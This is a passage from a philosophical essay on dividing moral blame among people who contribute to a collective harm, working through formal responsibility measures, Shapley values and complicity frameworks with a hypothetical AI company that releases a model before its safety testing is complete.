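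Using the 0.2-day difference to measure blame gives strange results. Suppose B leaves and the replacement takes the job. She brings the release forward by 1.8 days, but if she had declined, B might have stayed and brought it forward by 2.0. Compared with that alternative, she has delayed the release by 0.2 days and deserves thanks. Each of them would therefore bear little or no blame for doing the job, although whoever does it speeds up the project by about two days.

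The oddity grows with the size of the team. If forty engineers each bring the release forward by two days and the effects add up, together they bring it forward by eighty days. Comparing each engineer with their replacement reduces the total to eight days. But each may be replaceable only because the others stay. The company may find it easy to replace one engineer and impossible to replace forty, so if all of them refused, the delay could be far longer than eight days.

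Counting the full 2.0 days avoids these results. It also fits the ordinary view that a hired killer is no less guilty because his client could have hired someone else. But it can't handle overdetermination. If the release had to wait for chips anyway, B's work didn't bring it forward at all, and B would be blameless for a reason B may not have known about.

Judging B by participation also avoids that problem, but it doesn't distinguish B from a colleague whose work brought the release forward by twenty days. It can establish that B has something to answer for, and it does so better than either number. The 0.2 is still useful. If B stayed out of an honest and well-founded belief that a replacement would do more harm, that belief is part of B's justification. B is not excused on either figure merely because someone else was willing to do the work. How much B has to answer for is a separate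 question, which philosophers and computer scientists have tried to answer with formal measures of contribution.

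## Can each member's share of the blame be measured?

To help engineers check software, computer scientists have devised scores for how much each part of a program contributes to what the whole program does. These scores can also be applied to people, and they are useful for collective harms because they can give a positive number to someone whose act, taken alone, changed nothing.

### How far was each person from being decisive?

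Chockler and Halpern, in *Responsibility and Blame* (2004), start from an election that a candidate wins by eleven votes to nil. No voter could have changed the result alone, so if we only ask what would have happened without each vote, we find no causes at all. Yet the candidate won because of those votes. Chockler and Halpern therefore count how many other votes would have had to change before a particular vote decided the election. They define an act's degree of responsibility for an outcome as

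1/(*k* + 1)

where *k* is the smallest number of other changes after which the outcome would depend on that act. An act that did not help to cause the outcome scores 0.

In the 11–0 election, five other voters would have to switch sides before any one voter became decisive, so *k* is 5 and each voter scores 1/6. If the candidate wins 6–5, each of his six supporters could have reversed the result alone, so *k* is 0 and each scores 1. The five people who voted against him score 0.

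Any nine of Ludwig's gang of ten could have killed their victim, so each member would score 1/2. This is an improvement on the Absolution Principle, which clears them all. But a gang could still lower every member's score by bringing more men than it needs. If the gang had nineteen men and nine were enough, each would score only 1/11.

The score also doesn't reflect the size of a contribution. In another of Chockler and Halpern's examples, one person dumps 900 pounds of rubbish on a porch, another dumps 100 pounds, and the porch collapses because it can hold only 999. Removing either load would have prevented the collapse, so each person scores 1 under the paper's definition. (The paper prints 1/2, apparently by mistake.) Chockler and Halpern suggest weighting people by the size of their contributions, but their weighted formula also gives both people 1 here because each load was already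 decisive.

Chockler and Halpern concede that "degree of criticality" might have been a better name for their measure. They deliberately left out people's intentions and the alternatives open to them, and they accept that a moral judgement needs both.

### What each person believed

A separate score, the degree of blame, accounts for what a person knew. It is the average of her degree of responsibility in each situation she thought possible before acting, weighted by how likely she thought each situation was.

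Their example is a firing squad of ten excellent marksmen, only one of whom has live bullets. None of them knows which, and the prisoner dies. The man with the live bullets has a degree of responsibility of 1 and the other nine have 0, but each of the ten has a degree of blame of 1/10. One score can even be 1 while the other is 0. A marksman who is wrongly certain that he has blanks has no blame for the shot that killed the prisoner, and one who is wrongly certain that he has live bullets has a degree of blame of 1 for firing a blank.

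Suppose B thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that the release date depends on B alone, a 50 per cent chance that one colleague would also have to stop work before B mattered, and a 30 per cent chance that B's work has no bearing on the date. B's degree of blame for the early release is then (0.2 × 1) + (0.5 × 1/2) + (0.3 × 0) = 0.45.

The same method would give C a score of 0 for the harm, because he never considered what the models could do. Chockler and Halpern acknowledge this difficulty with the example of a doctor who gives a patient a drug without knowing that it is dangerous for people with high blood pressure. If the calculation uses the doctor's actual beliefs, his blame for the death is 0. A lawyer could argue that he should have known about the danger and checked, and if the calculation uses what he would then have believed, his blame is high. The calculation works with either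 set of beliefs, so it can't settle the dispute between Lewis and Miller about whether C's ignorance excuses him.

### Doing what someone else would have done

The philosophers Braham and van Hees have studied the conditions that determine who has to answer for what, which they call the grounds of responsibility. Beckers explains in *Moral Responsibility for AI Systems* (2023) that they count an act as a cause if it is a necessary element of a set of conditions sufficient for the outcome. In Parfit's example of two men who shoot him at the same moment, each shot would have killed him by itself, so each is a cause.

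Braham and van Hees add that a person is responsible only if she thought some other act would have been less likely to cause the outcome. Joseph Halpern and Max Kleiman-Weiner instead require her to have thought that some other act would have made the outcome less likely. Usually both conditions are met or neither is, but Beckers constructs a case in which only the second is met. An assassin turns a switch that makes an explosion certain when it would otherwise have had a 60 per cent chance of happening. Because of the way the detonators are wired, turning the switch reduces the chance that his own choice causes the explosion from 60 to 40 per cent. He is plainly responsible, so Beckers gives priority to the chance of the outcome.

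But that condition alone would let off a firing squad in which every rifle is loaded and every marksman is sure that the others will shoot. Beckers therefore combines the two. On his definition, a person is responsible for an outcome if her act caused it and she believed that she had an alternative that would either

- have made the outcome less likely, or
- have left it just as likely while making it less likely that she caused it.

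The second option directly answers the claim that someone else would have done the work. If B is certain that an equally good replacement is waiting, refusing would not make the release less likely, but B is still responsible because refusing would keep B from helping to cause it. Williams's George, by contrast, believes that refusing the weapons job would make the harm more likely, because a keener chemist would take it. Neither option applies to him, so under Beckers's definition he is not responsible for the result. This seems right if George's belief is well founded. But the definition relies on the agent's own beliefs, and anyone who wants a well-paid job has a motive to believe that the next candidate would be worse.

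Beckers also defines a degree of responsibility, which is the sum of two numbers. The first is how much the person could have reduced the chance of the outcome. The second is how much she could then have reduced the chance of causing it, multiplied by a weight, α. Suppose B is sure that the rest of the project will go ahead and thinks there is a 90 per cent chance that someone else would do B's part. Refusing would reduce the chance of a release from 1 to 0.9, and the chance that B helped to cause it from 1 to 0, so B's score is 0.1 + α.

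Beckers does not give α a value. B scores 0.2 if α is 0.1 and 1.1 if it is 1. Most of B's score may therefore depend on how much it matters to have done something oneself when it would probably have happened anyway, which Williams and the utilitarians disagree about. The formula expresses their disagreement precisely, but someone still has to resolve it before B's score can be calculated.

### From the group's blame to each member's

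For a person acting alone, Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner also take account of what it would have cost her to act differently. In a slightly simplified form, their degree of blameworthiness is

δ × (*N* − *c*)/*N*

where δ is how much less likely the harm would have been if she had acted otherwise, *c* is the extra cost of doing so, and *N* is a number larger than any of the costs, chosen to set how much cost matters. If refusing would cut the chance of the release by 0.1, and losing the residence permit costs B 60 on a scale where *N* is 100, B's blameworthiness is 0.1 × 0.4 = 0.04.

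*Blameworthiness in Multi-Agent Settings* (Friedenberg and Halpern, 2019) gives an example where measuring each member's share of the blame fails. A hundred fishermen live by a lake, and the fish will die out if ten or more fishermen overfish. Each fisherman expects at least ten others to overfish, so he overfishes too, and the fish die out. Each has a blameworthiness close to 0 because he correctly believed that his own restraint would achieve nothing, even though the fishermen could have saved the fish together.

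Friedenberg and Halpern therefore score groups first. A group's blameworthiness depends on how much its members could have reduced the chance of the harm by coordinating, minus a discount for how difficult coordinating would have been. The fishermen's score is near 0 if they have no common language, which makes coordinating extremely hard, and near 1 if they could easily have agreed to fine anyone who overfished. The same method would suit rival AI developers, whose staff might have found it easy or almost impossible to agree on a testing standard.

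Friedenberg and Halpern divide the group's score among its members using the Shapley value, which the mathematician Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953 for sharing the gains from cooperation. The method considers how much the group's blameworthiness would rise as each member joined, if they joined one at a time. A member's Shapley value is the average rise when she joins, taken over all possible orders.

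They choose it because only this method meets three requirements. The members' shares must add up to the blame of the whole group. Changing people's names must not change their shares. And if a member adds at least as much blame to every possible group in one situation as in another, her share must be at least as large in that situation.

They then consider a committee of seven that needs four votes to pass a bill everyone agrees is good. Five members vote no, so it fails. One of the five believes that each of her six colleagues had a 60 per cent chance of voting yes, that joint lobbying would have raised those chances, and that changing her own vote would have cost her 2,000 units. Her blameworthiness is about 0.073, out of about 0.390 for the whole group. For a colleague with the same beliefs, except that changing her vote would have cost her 500 units, it is about 0.120.

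A member who voted yes still gets a 0.022 share of the blame, because she could have helped to persuade the others. D, who argued against the early release, might also get a small share if D could easily have organised colleagues and did not try. But each person acts only once in the model, so it leaves out the months of meetings in which D might have tried.

### Three people and one release

To see how the measures differ, suppose the company can release a model only if A does the pretraining and at least one of two engineers, B and F, writes the training code. All three do their work, and the company releases the model.

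A could have stopped the release alone, so A's degree of responsibility is 1. B could have stopped it only if F had also refused, so *k* is 1 and B's degree is 1/2. F's degree is 1/2 for the same reason.

For the Shapley value, suppose that any group able to stop the release has a blameworthiness of 1, that every other group has 0, and that refusing costs nothing. There are six orders in which the three could join a group of people refusing to work:

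| Order of joining | Who makes the group able to stop the release? |
|---|---|
| A, B, F | A |
| A, F, B | A |
| B, A, F | A |
| F, A, B | A |
| B, F, A | F |
| F, B, A | B |

A makes the difference in four orders out of six and the engineers in one each, so the shares are 2/3, 1/6 and 1/6.

Braham and van Hees have argued that their test for causes can also support degrees of causation. One simple way is to list the groups whose work was enough for the release and count, for each person, the groups in which that person was necessary. A and B together were enough, as were A and F, and all three. A was necessary in all of these groups, while B and F were each necessary only when paired with A. The counts are 3, 1 and 1, or 3/5, 1/5 and 1/5 of the total.

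| Measure | A | B | F | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Degree of responsibility | 1 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 2 |
| Shapley value | 2/3 | 1/6 | 1/6 | 1 |
| Count of sufficient groups, as a share | 3/5 | 1/5 | 1/5 | 1 |

The degree of responsibility depends only on the shortest route by which someone could have become decisive, while the Shapley value counts every route and makes the shares add up. The difference matters in a reversed case, which has the same structure as the running example in *A Game-Theoretic Account of Responsibility Allocation* (2021). Suppose the release will go ahead unless A and at least one engineer refuse. For each of A, B and F, the smallest group that includes them and could stop the release now has two members, so each has a degree of responsibility of 1/2. As the paper points out, this ignores that A belongs to both of the pairs that could have stopped it.

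The Shapley value does reflect this, and again gives A 2/3. But the shares are now the same as in the original case, even though A could have stopped the release alone in that case and needs help in this one. If it is worse to let something happen when one could have prevented it alone, the Shapley value does not reflect a relevant difference that the degree of responsibility does.

The rows in the table describe A's and B's positions in the project, but two people in the same position can deserve very different amounts of blame. The table doesn't show whether A pushed for the release or B begged for a delay.

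### A formula for complicity

Lepora and Goodin (2013), in *On Complicity and Compromise*, include people's purposes. Their book draws on experience of emergency medicine in war zones, where an aid agency may have to supply a warlord in order to feed the people he is starving. They offer a formula for complicity, by which they mean contributing to a wrong that someone else commits. The online summary *Lepora and Goodin on Complicity* prints it as

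`CB = (RF*BF*CF) + (RF*SP)`

The terms are:

- CB, complicit blameworthiness, the result;
- RF, the responsibility factor, which depends on whether the person acted voluntarily, knew that she was contributing and knew that the act she contributed to was wrong;
- BF, the badness factor, which is how bad the main wrong was;
- CF, the contribution factor, which depends on how essential her help was, how close it came to the wrong in the chain of causes, when it happened, whether it could be reversed, and whether she made the plan or followed it;
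- SP, shared purpose, which is how far she shared the wrongdoers' aims.

RF appears in both halves of the formula, so someone who acted under complete compulsion scores 0 however much she helped. She also scores 0 if she could not have known that she was contributing or that the act was wrong. Ignorance that she could and should have corrected does not bring the score to 0, so C's ignorance does so only if C had no way of finding out. Someone who shares none of the wrongdoers' aims can still score above 0 through the first half of the formula.

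BF concerns the wrong itself, not the character of whoever committed it. Reading notes on the sixth chapter of Chiara Lepora and Robert Goodin's *On Complicity and Compromise* (2013) include a case in which Sam threatens to kill Jim's wife unless Jim shoots a woman. Jim does the worse thing, but Sam is more to blame because Jim acts under duress. Similarly, an executive who threatens to sack B can be more to blame than B for code that only B wrote.

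This example applies the formula to the developer, with the executives' decision to release the model before testing was complete as the main wrong. Each factor is scored from 0 to 1, and the values below are invented. A knew what was happening and was free to refuse. B also knew, but was under pressure. C made a small contribution and should have asked what the models could do.

| | RF | BF | CF | SP | CB |
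|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.4 + 0.5 = 0.9 |
| B | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.2 + 0 = 0.2 |
| C | 0.25 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0 | 0.04 + 0 = 0.04 |

A and B contributed equally, but A's score is four and a half times B's, and more than half of it comes from shared purpose. The score therefore depends on which purpose A shared. A wanted to win the race. If A also wanted to skip the tests to do so, 0.5 for shared purpose may be fair. If A thought the tests should be finished, A did not share the wrongful part of the plan, and A's score falls to 0.4. If A helped to plan the early release, A is one of the main wrongdoers, and a formula for secondary contributors does not apply.

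The comparison also depends on the scale used for badness. If we score badness out of 10 instead of out of 1, so that BF is 8, A gets 4.5 and B gets 2. A's score is now little more than twice B's, although nothing about either person has changed. This happens because the formula adds a term that includes badness to one that does not. For the same reason, sharing a shoplifter's aims adds as much to someone's score as sharing a murderer's, unless the scorer has already allowed for the difference in SP. Multiplying SP by BF would remove both problems, but a shared purpose would then count for little when the wrong is minor.

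Lepora and Goodin call the result *pro tanto* blameworthiness, meaning blame assessed before asking whether the act was justified overall. An aid agency that supplies the warlord may have done the best thing available, but Lepora and Goodin would still count its help to him as a wrong. Similarly, taking the weapons job could be George's best option, and on their view his contribution to the work would still be a wrong.

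### How ordinary people divide blame

*Causality and Responsibility for Formal Verification and Beyond* (Chockler 2016) reports that experiments have shown that the degree of responsibility captures, at a qualitative level, how people allocate responsibility. Since the early work on the measure, psychologists have found reasons to add to it. They distinguish pivotality, whether a person made a difference to the outcome, from criticality, how important she seemed to the outcome before anyone had acted. A model that combines pivotality and criticality explains the results of earlier studies, and an experiment that varied both further supported it. In the release case, both considerations would lead people to blame A most, since everyone knew from the start that nothing could happen without A.

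People also consider whether someone acted in character. Beckers discusses work on this by Lara Kirfel and David Lagnado. When either of two acts would have been enough for the outcome, people hold the person who acted as usual more responsible, but when both acts were necessary, they hold the person who acted unusually more responsible. Beckers thinks this is because of what each person could expect. If F almost never finishes on time, B can expect the release to depend on B's work, so B is more responsible when both finish on time.

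In three studies with 1,153 participants in total, Lima, Grgić-Hlača and Cha (2023, *Blaming Humans and Machines*) measured how much people blamed an AI system, its designers and its users for harmful decisions. A simple explanation of the decision had no effect on blame, but if the explanation was plainly discriminatory, for example because it relied on race or gender, people blamed the designers and users more. How much people blamed designers depended most on how unfair the decision was, while how much they blamed users depended most on how harmful it was.

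Participants assigned a lot of blame to both developers and users. Lima and colleagues interpret this as a sign that people hold several parties jointly responsible. It suggests that if attackers used a company's model against a hospital, the public would blame the company as well as the attackers. But the studies treated developers as a single party, so they don't show how people would compare a head of pretraining with a cluster engineer. Participants also decided for themselves what "blame" meant.

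### Must the shares add up to one?

Suppose we start counting an executive in the release case. The release always needed her approval, as well as A's work and that of one engineer. The Shapley values become 5/12 for her, 5/12 for A and 1/12 for each engineer. A's share has fallen from 2/3 to 5/12, and B's has halved, although neither has done anything differently. Their degrees of responsibility remain 1 for A and 1/2 for B.

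The philosopher Michael Zimmerman, like Parfit, objected to treating blame as a fixed sum to be divided. *Responsibility and the ‘Pie Fallacy’* (2021) calls this mistake the "pie fallacy". How responsible someone is for an outcome depends on facts about her, the outcome and how the two are related, not on how responsible anyone else is.

Two cases in *Moral Responsibility for Another’s Free Intentional Action* support the objection. In one, Stringer shoots Mouzone dead. In the other, he brings about the killing through Omar, who acts freely. The paper argues that the presence of another free agent does not in itself make Stringer any less to blame, and that Omar is presumably fully to blame as well. A person is "fully" to blame here if he has no excuse and deserves blame in proportion to the badness that he intended and foresaw, which can be true of two people at once. In *On complicity and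 compromise* (2017), a précis of their book of the same name, Lepora and Goodin likewise write that when people commit a wrong together, each bears full responsibility for the outcome.

Friedenberg and Halpern have a partial reply, because their shares need not add up to one. They add up to the group's blameworthiness, which was 0.390 for the committee and might be much lower for people who could hardly coordinate. But once that figure is fixed, one person's share can rise only if someone else's falls. Friedenberg and Halpern report that the philosopher David Cooper compared collective responsibility to a stew, whose flavour comes from the ingredients in combination, so that no definite amount of it can be credited to each. They accept that he would probably reject their requirement that the shares add up to the group's total.

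A better defence of dividing blame starts with a common complaint that Chockler and Halpern quote from voters: "Don't just blame me; I wasn't the only one who voted for him!" The complaint may have some merit, because when many people contribute, each usually has less control over the result, and control matters to blame. But then the reduction in blame comes from the loss of control, not from the number of contributors. A was still indispensable after we counted the executive, so A can't use this excuse.

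Zimmerman's side seems to have the better argument about blame. Compensation is different, because the hospitals have a limited amount of damage to recover and somebody has to divide that amount among those who owe it. Friedenberg and Halpern note that other researchers have used the Shapley value to do this when several people cause a loss one after another, and found that it fitted some earlier court decisions. Even so, American law sometimes lets a victim recover the whole sum from any one wrongdoer, who must then try to collect from the others.

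Collins and de Haan, in *Interconnected Blameworthiness*, distinguish the degree of a person's blameworthiness (how much blame she deserves) from its scope (how much she is to blame for). They argue that the scope widens to include other people's contributions when members of a group share intentions, influence one another and know what the others are doing. B worked closely with F and knew what F was doing, so B might have to answer for F's code as well as B's own. That would not reduce what F has to answer for, and B's degree of blame might still be low.

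### Where would the numbers come from?

The other main objection is that nobody can measure what goes into these formulas. Some inputs are hard to obtain, such as the probability that B assigned to being replaced. Others are values that someone has to choose, such as α, or the *N* that determines how much cost matters. Friedenberg and Halpern acknowledge that how to choose these inputs is an open question. They suggest we could use the person's own beliefs and costs, or those that society thinks reasonable.

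The choice of model can also change the answer even when the facts are clear. In one of Chockler and Halpern's examples, Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle. Suzy's rock hits first and breaks it, but Billy's would have broken it a moment later. Suzy's degree of responsibility is 1 if the model allows for Billy missing, and 1/2 if it rules that out because he never misses. A dispute about B could likewise depend on whether the model allows for F falling ill.

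Sara Bernstein argues in *Causal Proportions and Moral Responsibility* that the leading theories of causation cannot capture the causal differences that matter when we judge people's contributions. If she is right, better records of who wrote which code would not be enough to make these scores track blame.

One reply is that we can reliably rank people by blame even if we can't reliably measure how much each deserves. In Lepora and Goodin's formula, if A is at least as high as B on every factor and clearly higher on responsibility and shared purpose, A comes out above B whatever positive values we choose. The size of the gap is meaningless because no one can check the values behind it, but the order doesn't depend on the exact values. A company investigating the hospital attack could therefore sensibly rank the people involved without claiming that A was 4.5 times as much to blame as B.

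This reply doesn't help when one person is more to blame than another in some respects and less in others. B contributed more than C and knew more, but was under pressure that C did not face. In the table above, B scores 0.2 and C scores 0.04. If the threat to B's residence permit reduces B's responsibility factor from 0.5 to 0.1, B's score falls to 0.1 × 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.04, the same as C's. A slightly stronger threat would give B, who wrote the code, a lower score than C, who never asked what it was for.

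## How do active and passive participants differ in blame?

Most people would probably say that A, who leads pretraining, deserves more blame than C, who maintains the cluster, because A took an active part in the project and C only went along with it. But A and C differ in at least four ways:

- A works on the model itself, and C works on the machines that train it.
- A wants the company to win the race, and C has no view on the matter.
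- A leads a team and has the executives' attention, and C has neither.
- A pushed the project forward, and C, as far as the release was concerned, merely failed to object.

These differences don't always occur together. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Feinberg thought that we must judge situation by situation, because people's contributions vary in initiative, importance and authority, which can't be measured on a common scale. We can still learn something by comparing cases that differ in only one of these ways.

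### Changing one thing at a time

Suppose C moves to the pretraining team but stays as junior and uninterested as before. C's work is now closer to the harm. Lepora and Goodin think this can matter, because an act is less certain to lead to a wrong when more chance events and choices lie between them.

However, a participant further from the harm can be more important to it than one who is closer. Lepora and Goodin measure how central a contribution is by taking each way the wrong might come about, weighting it by its probability, and working out the proportion of cases in which the contribution would be necessary. Suppose, with invented numbers, that there is a 60 per cent chance that the company will train the model on its own cluster with A in charge, a 30 per cent chance that it will use its own cluster with A's deputy in charge, and a 10 per cent chance that it will rent computers and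 keep A. If only C can keep the cluster running, C is necessary in 90 per cent of cases and A in 70 per cent, so C's contribution is more central even though C never touches the model.

If C stayed at the cluster and did the same repairs in the same hours, but shared A's ambition to win, only C's attitude would have changed. In practice the work would probably change too. Lepora and Goodin distinguish people who adopt a plan from people who merely accept it. Those who adopt it watch what the others are doing and adjust their own work to make the plan succeed, while those who merely accept it do exactly what it requires, even when they can see that this won't achieve its purpose. An ambitious C would come in on Sunday to fix a fault that an indifferent C would leave until Monday. Some of the extra blame we attach to sharing an aim is therefore for the extra help, and the rest depends on how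 bad the aim is.

Authority seems to make a larger difference. If A were one of thirty people on the pretraining team, with the same hopes and skills, A would still have contributed to the model but could not be blamed for wasting influence A never had. If C had the power to refuse computing time to any project without a safety plan, C's failure to ask what the models could do would look much worse.

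People with authority also tend to help make the plans that others follow. Lepora and Goodin compare a scientist who helps plan a nuclear bomb with one who does a technical job on it just for the pay, following someone else's specification. Both are complicit, but their roles in the plan are very different.

Finally, failing to object can be as blameworthy as acting, or nearly so. Suppose the company can't release a model until C clicks "approve", and C clicks without reading the test results. Then suppose instead that the release goes ahead at noon unless C clicks "stop", and C neither reads the results nor clicks. C has the same power and is just as careless in both cases. Someone who thinks that doing harm is worse in itself than allowing it may see a slight difference in blame, but it can't be a large one, because it depends entirely on how somebody designed the form. Omissions usually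 seem less blameworthy than acts because people who fail to act often know less, control less or have no particular duty to step in, and none of that is true of C.

### From joint wrongdoing to sitting nearby

Lepora and Goodin's classification, which *Lepora and Goodin on Complicity* sets out, is much finer than active and passive. To apply it to the developer, suppose the executives released the model early and also told customers it had passed its safety tests.

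| Kind of involvement | Meaning | Example at the developer | Part in the wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full joint wrongdoing | Sharing a plan and doing the same thing | Two executives sign the false statement together | Commits it |
| Co-operation | Sharing a plan and doing different parts of it | One executive writes the statement and another sends it | Commits it |
| Conspiracy | Forming a wrongful plan together | A and the executives agree on the early release and on what to tell customers | Commits it |
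| Collusion | Sharing a plan in secret | They use private messages so that the board won't find out | Commits it |
| Collaboration | Going along with other people's wrongful plan | B prepares the untested model for release, as instructed | Contributes |
| Complicity simpliciter | Contributing in some other way, when one knew or should have known | C keeps the cluster running and never asks what the models can do | Contributes |
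| Connivance | Tacitly assenting | A team leader notices the unfinished tests and looks away | Contributes only if it helps |
| Condoning | Forgiving the wrong | A director finds out afterwards and tells the executives to forget about it | Contributes only if it helps |
| Consorting | Keeping company with wrongdoers | An engineer goes climbing every week with an executive who he knows has lied | Contributes only if it helps |
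| Contiguity | Being physically close | A recruiter sits next to the release team | Contributes only if it helps |

If executives lie because they expect nobody to report them, people who look away are complicit. A director who forgives the executives afterwards cannot affect their first false statement, but may encourage a second. If the company had already closed, forgiving them might contribute to nothing. A recruiter who just sits there is not to blame unless doing so somehow helps.

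One person can appear in several rows. Someone who plans a bank robbery and then backs out shares full responsibility for the conspiracy but is only a contributor to the robbery. If A helped plan the early release and then left the company a week before it, A's position would be similar.

Whether a person commits a wrong or only contributes to it depends on whether they join in. Someone who gives money to a Scout troop, for example, contributes to its project without becoming a Scout. Employment makes this harder to judge, because an employee belongs to the company but may have had no part in a plan by its executives to deceive customers.

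Lepora and Goodin hold that anyone who knowingly contributes to what they know to be wrong meets the minimum standard for complicity, whatever their own purpose. In the chapter on this standard, parts of which Soyo_Kim (2025) reproduces in *Responsibility for Complicity*, a wife asks a doctor for drugs to keep her husband asleep while she sees her lover. The doctor knows the plan and agrees because she offers him a huge sum. He doesn't care whether her plan succeeds, and would be delighted if she lost the prescription and had to pay for another, but he is clearly complicit. An engineer who works only for the salary, and would happily be paid to train the same model twice, can't use indifference as a defence either.

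A contribution also needn't have any effect. Lepora and Goodin judge it by what one could reasonably have expected beforehand, so they count a back-up assassin who never has to fire as a contributor. An engineer whose code the company kept in reserve and never used would count too. Lawson (2013), in *Individual complicity in collective wrongdoing*, goes further and blames people who knowingly participate in a collective harm even if they don't causally contribute to it. The two views differ about someone who joins the release team and does work that could never have been useful.

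Mellema (2016), in *Complicity and Moral Accountability*, likewise requires an accomplice to perform a contributing act, but he adds that such an act is always blameworthy. Lepora and Goodin disagree, since a bank teller who opens the vault at gunpoint contributes to the robbery without deserving blame. Their view is better here, because calling someone complicit should leave room for her defence. The review *On Complicity and Compromise by Chiara Lepora and Robert E. Goodin* (2013) finds their framework "a bit clunky" but explains that its low threshold for complicity is meant to make people realise they have "a case to answer" before they have gone too far to turn back easily.

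The labels are less certain than the table suggests. *Complicity as Political Rhetoric* warns that complicity becomes contested as soon as anyone applies it to examples. For instance, B is a collaborator if B only complied with the plan but a co-operator if B had come to treat it as B's own, and B may not know which is true.

### When is it wrong to say nothing?

If complicity requires a contribution, it is hard to explain how someone can be complicit by staying silent. The philosopher J. L. A. Donohue (2024) discusses this problem in *Silence as Complicity and Action as Silence*, using the example of Benedict, a board member of a large corporation. Benedict knows that the corporation is doing something seriously wrong but doesn't tell the other directors, the regulators, or the press. He seems complicit, even though he may have no intention of helping and speaking up might have changed nothing.

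Donohue's explanation is that people have duties concerning how others deliberate, and that someone who fails in such a duty with respect to a wrong is complicit in that wrong. Benedict has such a duty because he is a director. On this view, we can't tell whether C's silence was wrong until we know what C had a duty to say.

A job can create a duty to act, as it does for anyone whose task is to review a model's safety. A person's past actions can also create one. If B finds a dangerous flaw in code that B wrote, B has a stronger reason to report it than a colleague who finds it by chance. Someone may also have a duty because she can prevent a serious harm with little sacrifice. C could have spent a few minutes asking on the company's internal forum what the models could do. Secretly copying the test results and giving them to a newspaper would have been a far greater sacrifice, so C's failure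 to do that is much easier to excuse.

Donohue also draws on Jennifer Lackey's view that we have a duty to object when people say things that are false, unwarranted or harmful. Lackey compares it to the duty of charity, which requires us to give but not on every occasion. How strongly the duty to object applies depends partly on what others are doing and on a person's social position, because objecting is riskier for some people than for others. A recent graduate on a temporary visa who stays quiet after such a remark in a meeting may therefore be less to blame than a senior researcher who does the same.

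More controversially, Lackey holds that the duty to object doesn't depend on how likely people are to accept the objection. Miller would excuse an employee who could not have influenced the decision. These positions are compatible if we separate blame for staying silent from blame for the resulting harm. If C hears an executive tell a staff meeting that the tests are complete, and knows they aren't, C may be to blame for letting colleagues believe it, even if nothing C said could have delayed the release. It doesn't follow that C is to blame for the deaths at the hospitals.

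Donohue extends the account from silence to action with the example of Betsy, who drives Adam to a bank that he then robs. By driving him, Betsy acts as though the robbery were permissible, and so fails to take reasonable care not to encourage a false belief. Donohue thinks that what her driving expresses doesn't depend on her beliefs or words, so she may express that the robbery is permissible even if she argued against it the whole way.

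This part of the account is less persuasive. If Betsy has told Adam plainly that the robbery is wrong, he is unlikely to conclude from her driving that it is permissible. The more obvious objection to her driving is that it gets him to the bank. Likewise, if an engineer protests in writing and then finishes the code, her colleagues know what she thinks. If she is to blame for finishing it, this is mainly because the company can now use it.

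### Sharing responsibility for a climate

Some philosophers expect far more of people who stand by. Writing about German guilt, Karl Jaspers held that human solidarity makes each person jointly responsible for every injustice in the world, especially for crimes committed in her presence or with her knowledge. In his view, anyone who does less than she can to prevent such crimes shares the guilt for them. Hardly anyone at the developer could meet this standard, since even D, who argued against the release, could presumably have done more. The standard also separates blame from control, as its critics complain.

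Larry May, whom the Stanford Encyclopedia counts among Jaspers's followers, gives a more usable version in *Sharing Responsibility* (1992). He argues that members of a group share responsibility for harms that the group's attitudes and inaction make more likely. Suppose staff at the developer regularly joke about the safety team, and anyone who asks about delaying a release gets a reputation for being slow. Nobody orders an early release, but the executives learn that they can order one without much complaint. On May's view, C shares some responsibility for the result if C joined in the jokes, or heard them every day and didn't object.

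This captures something that a record of who approved what would leave out. It also ties responsibility partly to control, because C can decide whether to laugh. But it makes C responsible only for helping to create a risk, not for everything people later did because of it.

May also argues that people who see their moral standing as tied to their group's will be less inclined to ignore evils that only a community can prevent. If true, this is a reason to encourage people to feel responsible, but it doesn't show that they are. Anthony Appiah is more cautious. He describes people as morally tainted by their community's actions only where strong causal connections link them to the harm. A single laugh in the canteen would hardly qualify.

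### Principals, accessories and joint criminal enterprises

Criminal law distinguishes the principal, who commits a crime, from an accessory, who helps or encourages the principal. In a bank robbery, the person who takes the money is a principal and the getaway driver may be an accessory. Legal scholars disagree about whether an accessory must want the crime to happen or need only know that their help will make it possible.

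War crimes tribunals have also used the doctrine of joint criminal enterprise, which makes each member of an organised group responsible for crimes the group commits in carrying out a common plan. In 2003 the appeals chamber of the tribunal for the former Yugoslavia explained that someone who shares the purpose of the enterprise takes part in committing the crime and is more than an accessory, but that nobody is liable just for being a member. Courts still use the doctrine, and in September 2026 the Kosovo Specialist Chambers convicted Hashim Thaci, a former president of Kosovo, and three others of war crimes, ruling that they had belonged to such an enterprise.

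An early case with a similar basis comes from Essen, where in December 1944 a German captain sent three captured British airmen through the town with a soldier as escort. He ordered the soldier, loudly enough for the gathering crowd to hear, not to interfere if civilians molested the prisoners. The crowd beat the airmen and threw them off a bridge, and all three died. A British military court later tried the captain along with others. He had not hit anyone, but he had told the crowd that nobody would stop them. The soldier could have failed badly just by staying passive, because the prisoners were in his charge.

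At the developer, too, membership alone isn't enough for blame, and a person in authority can contribute a great deal to harm by letting it be known that nobody will intervene. An executive who announces that no one will lose a bonus over unfinished tests does something similar, though far less wicked.

The doctrine of joint criminal enterprise fits this case poorly. It requires a criminal plan, and releasing a model before the tests are complete may not be a crime. The criminals who attacked the hospitals were not members of the company, and its staff did not share their purpose. Critics also complain that the doctrine makes convictions too easy and punishments too severe, which is a reason not to copy it loosely when assigning moral blame. But *Legal versus Moral Complicity* argues that moral complicity usually covers more conduct than legal complicity does, so an engineer whom no court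 could convict may still deserve some blame.

### Munitions workers and army cooks

The ethics of war offers a closer comparison with people who supply a project without carrying out its most harmful part. *Guns, Food, and Liability to Attack in War* (Fabre, 2009) considers civilian workers who supply an army with weapons, food, shelter, protective clothing or medical care. An army needs all of these to fight, so usefulness alone can't explain why many people think an enemy may attack munitions workers but not cooks.

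One explanation is that the cook does an ordinary peacetime job. *May the Well-Being of Non-Combatants* draws roughly this line, treating munitions factory workers and programmers of weapons systems as combatants. Soldiers need food even when they are not fighting, but they need shells only to fight.

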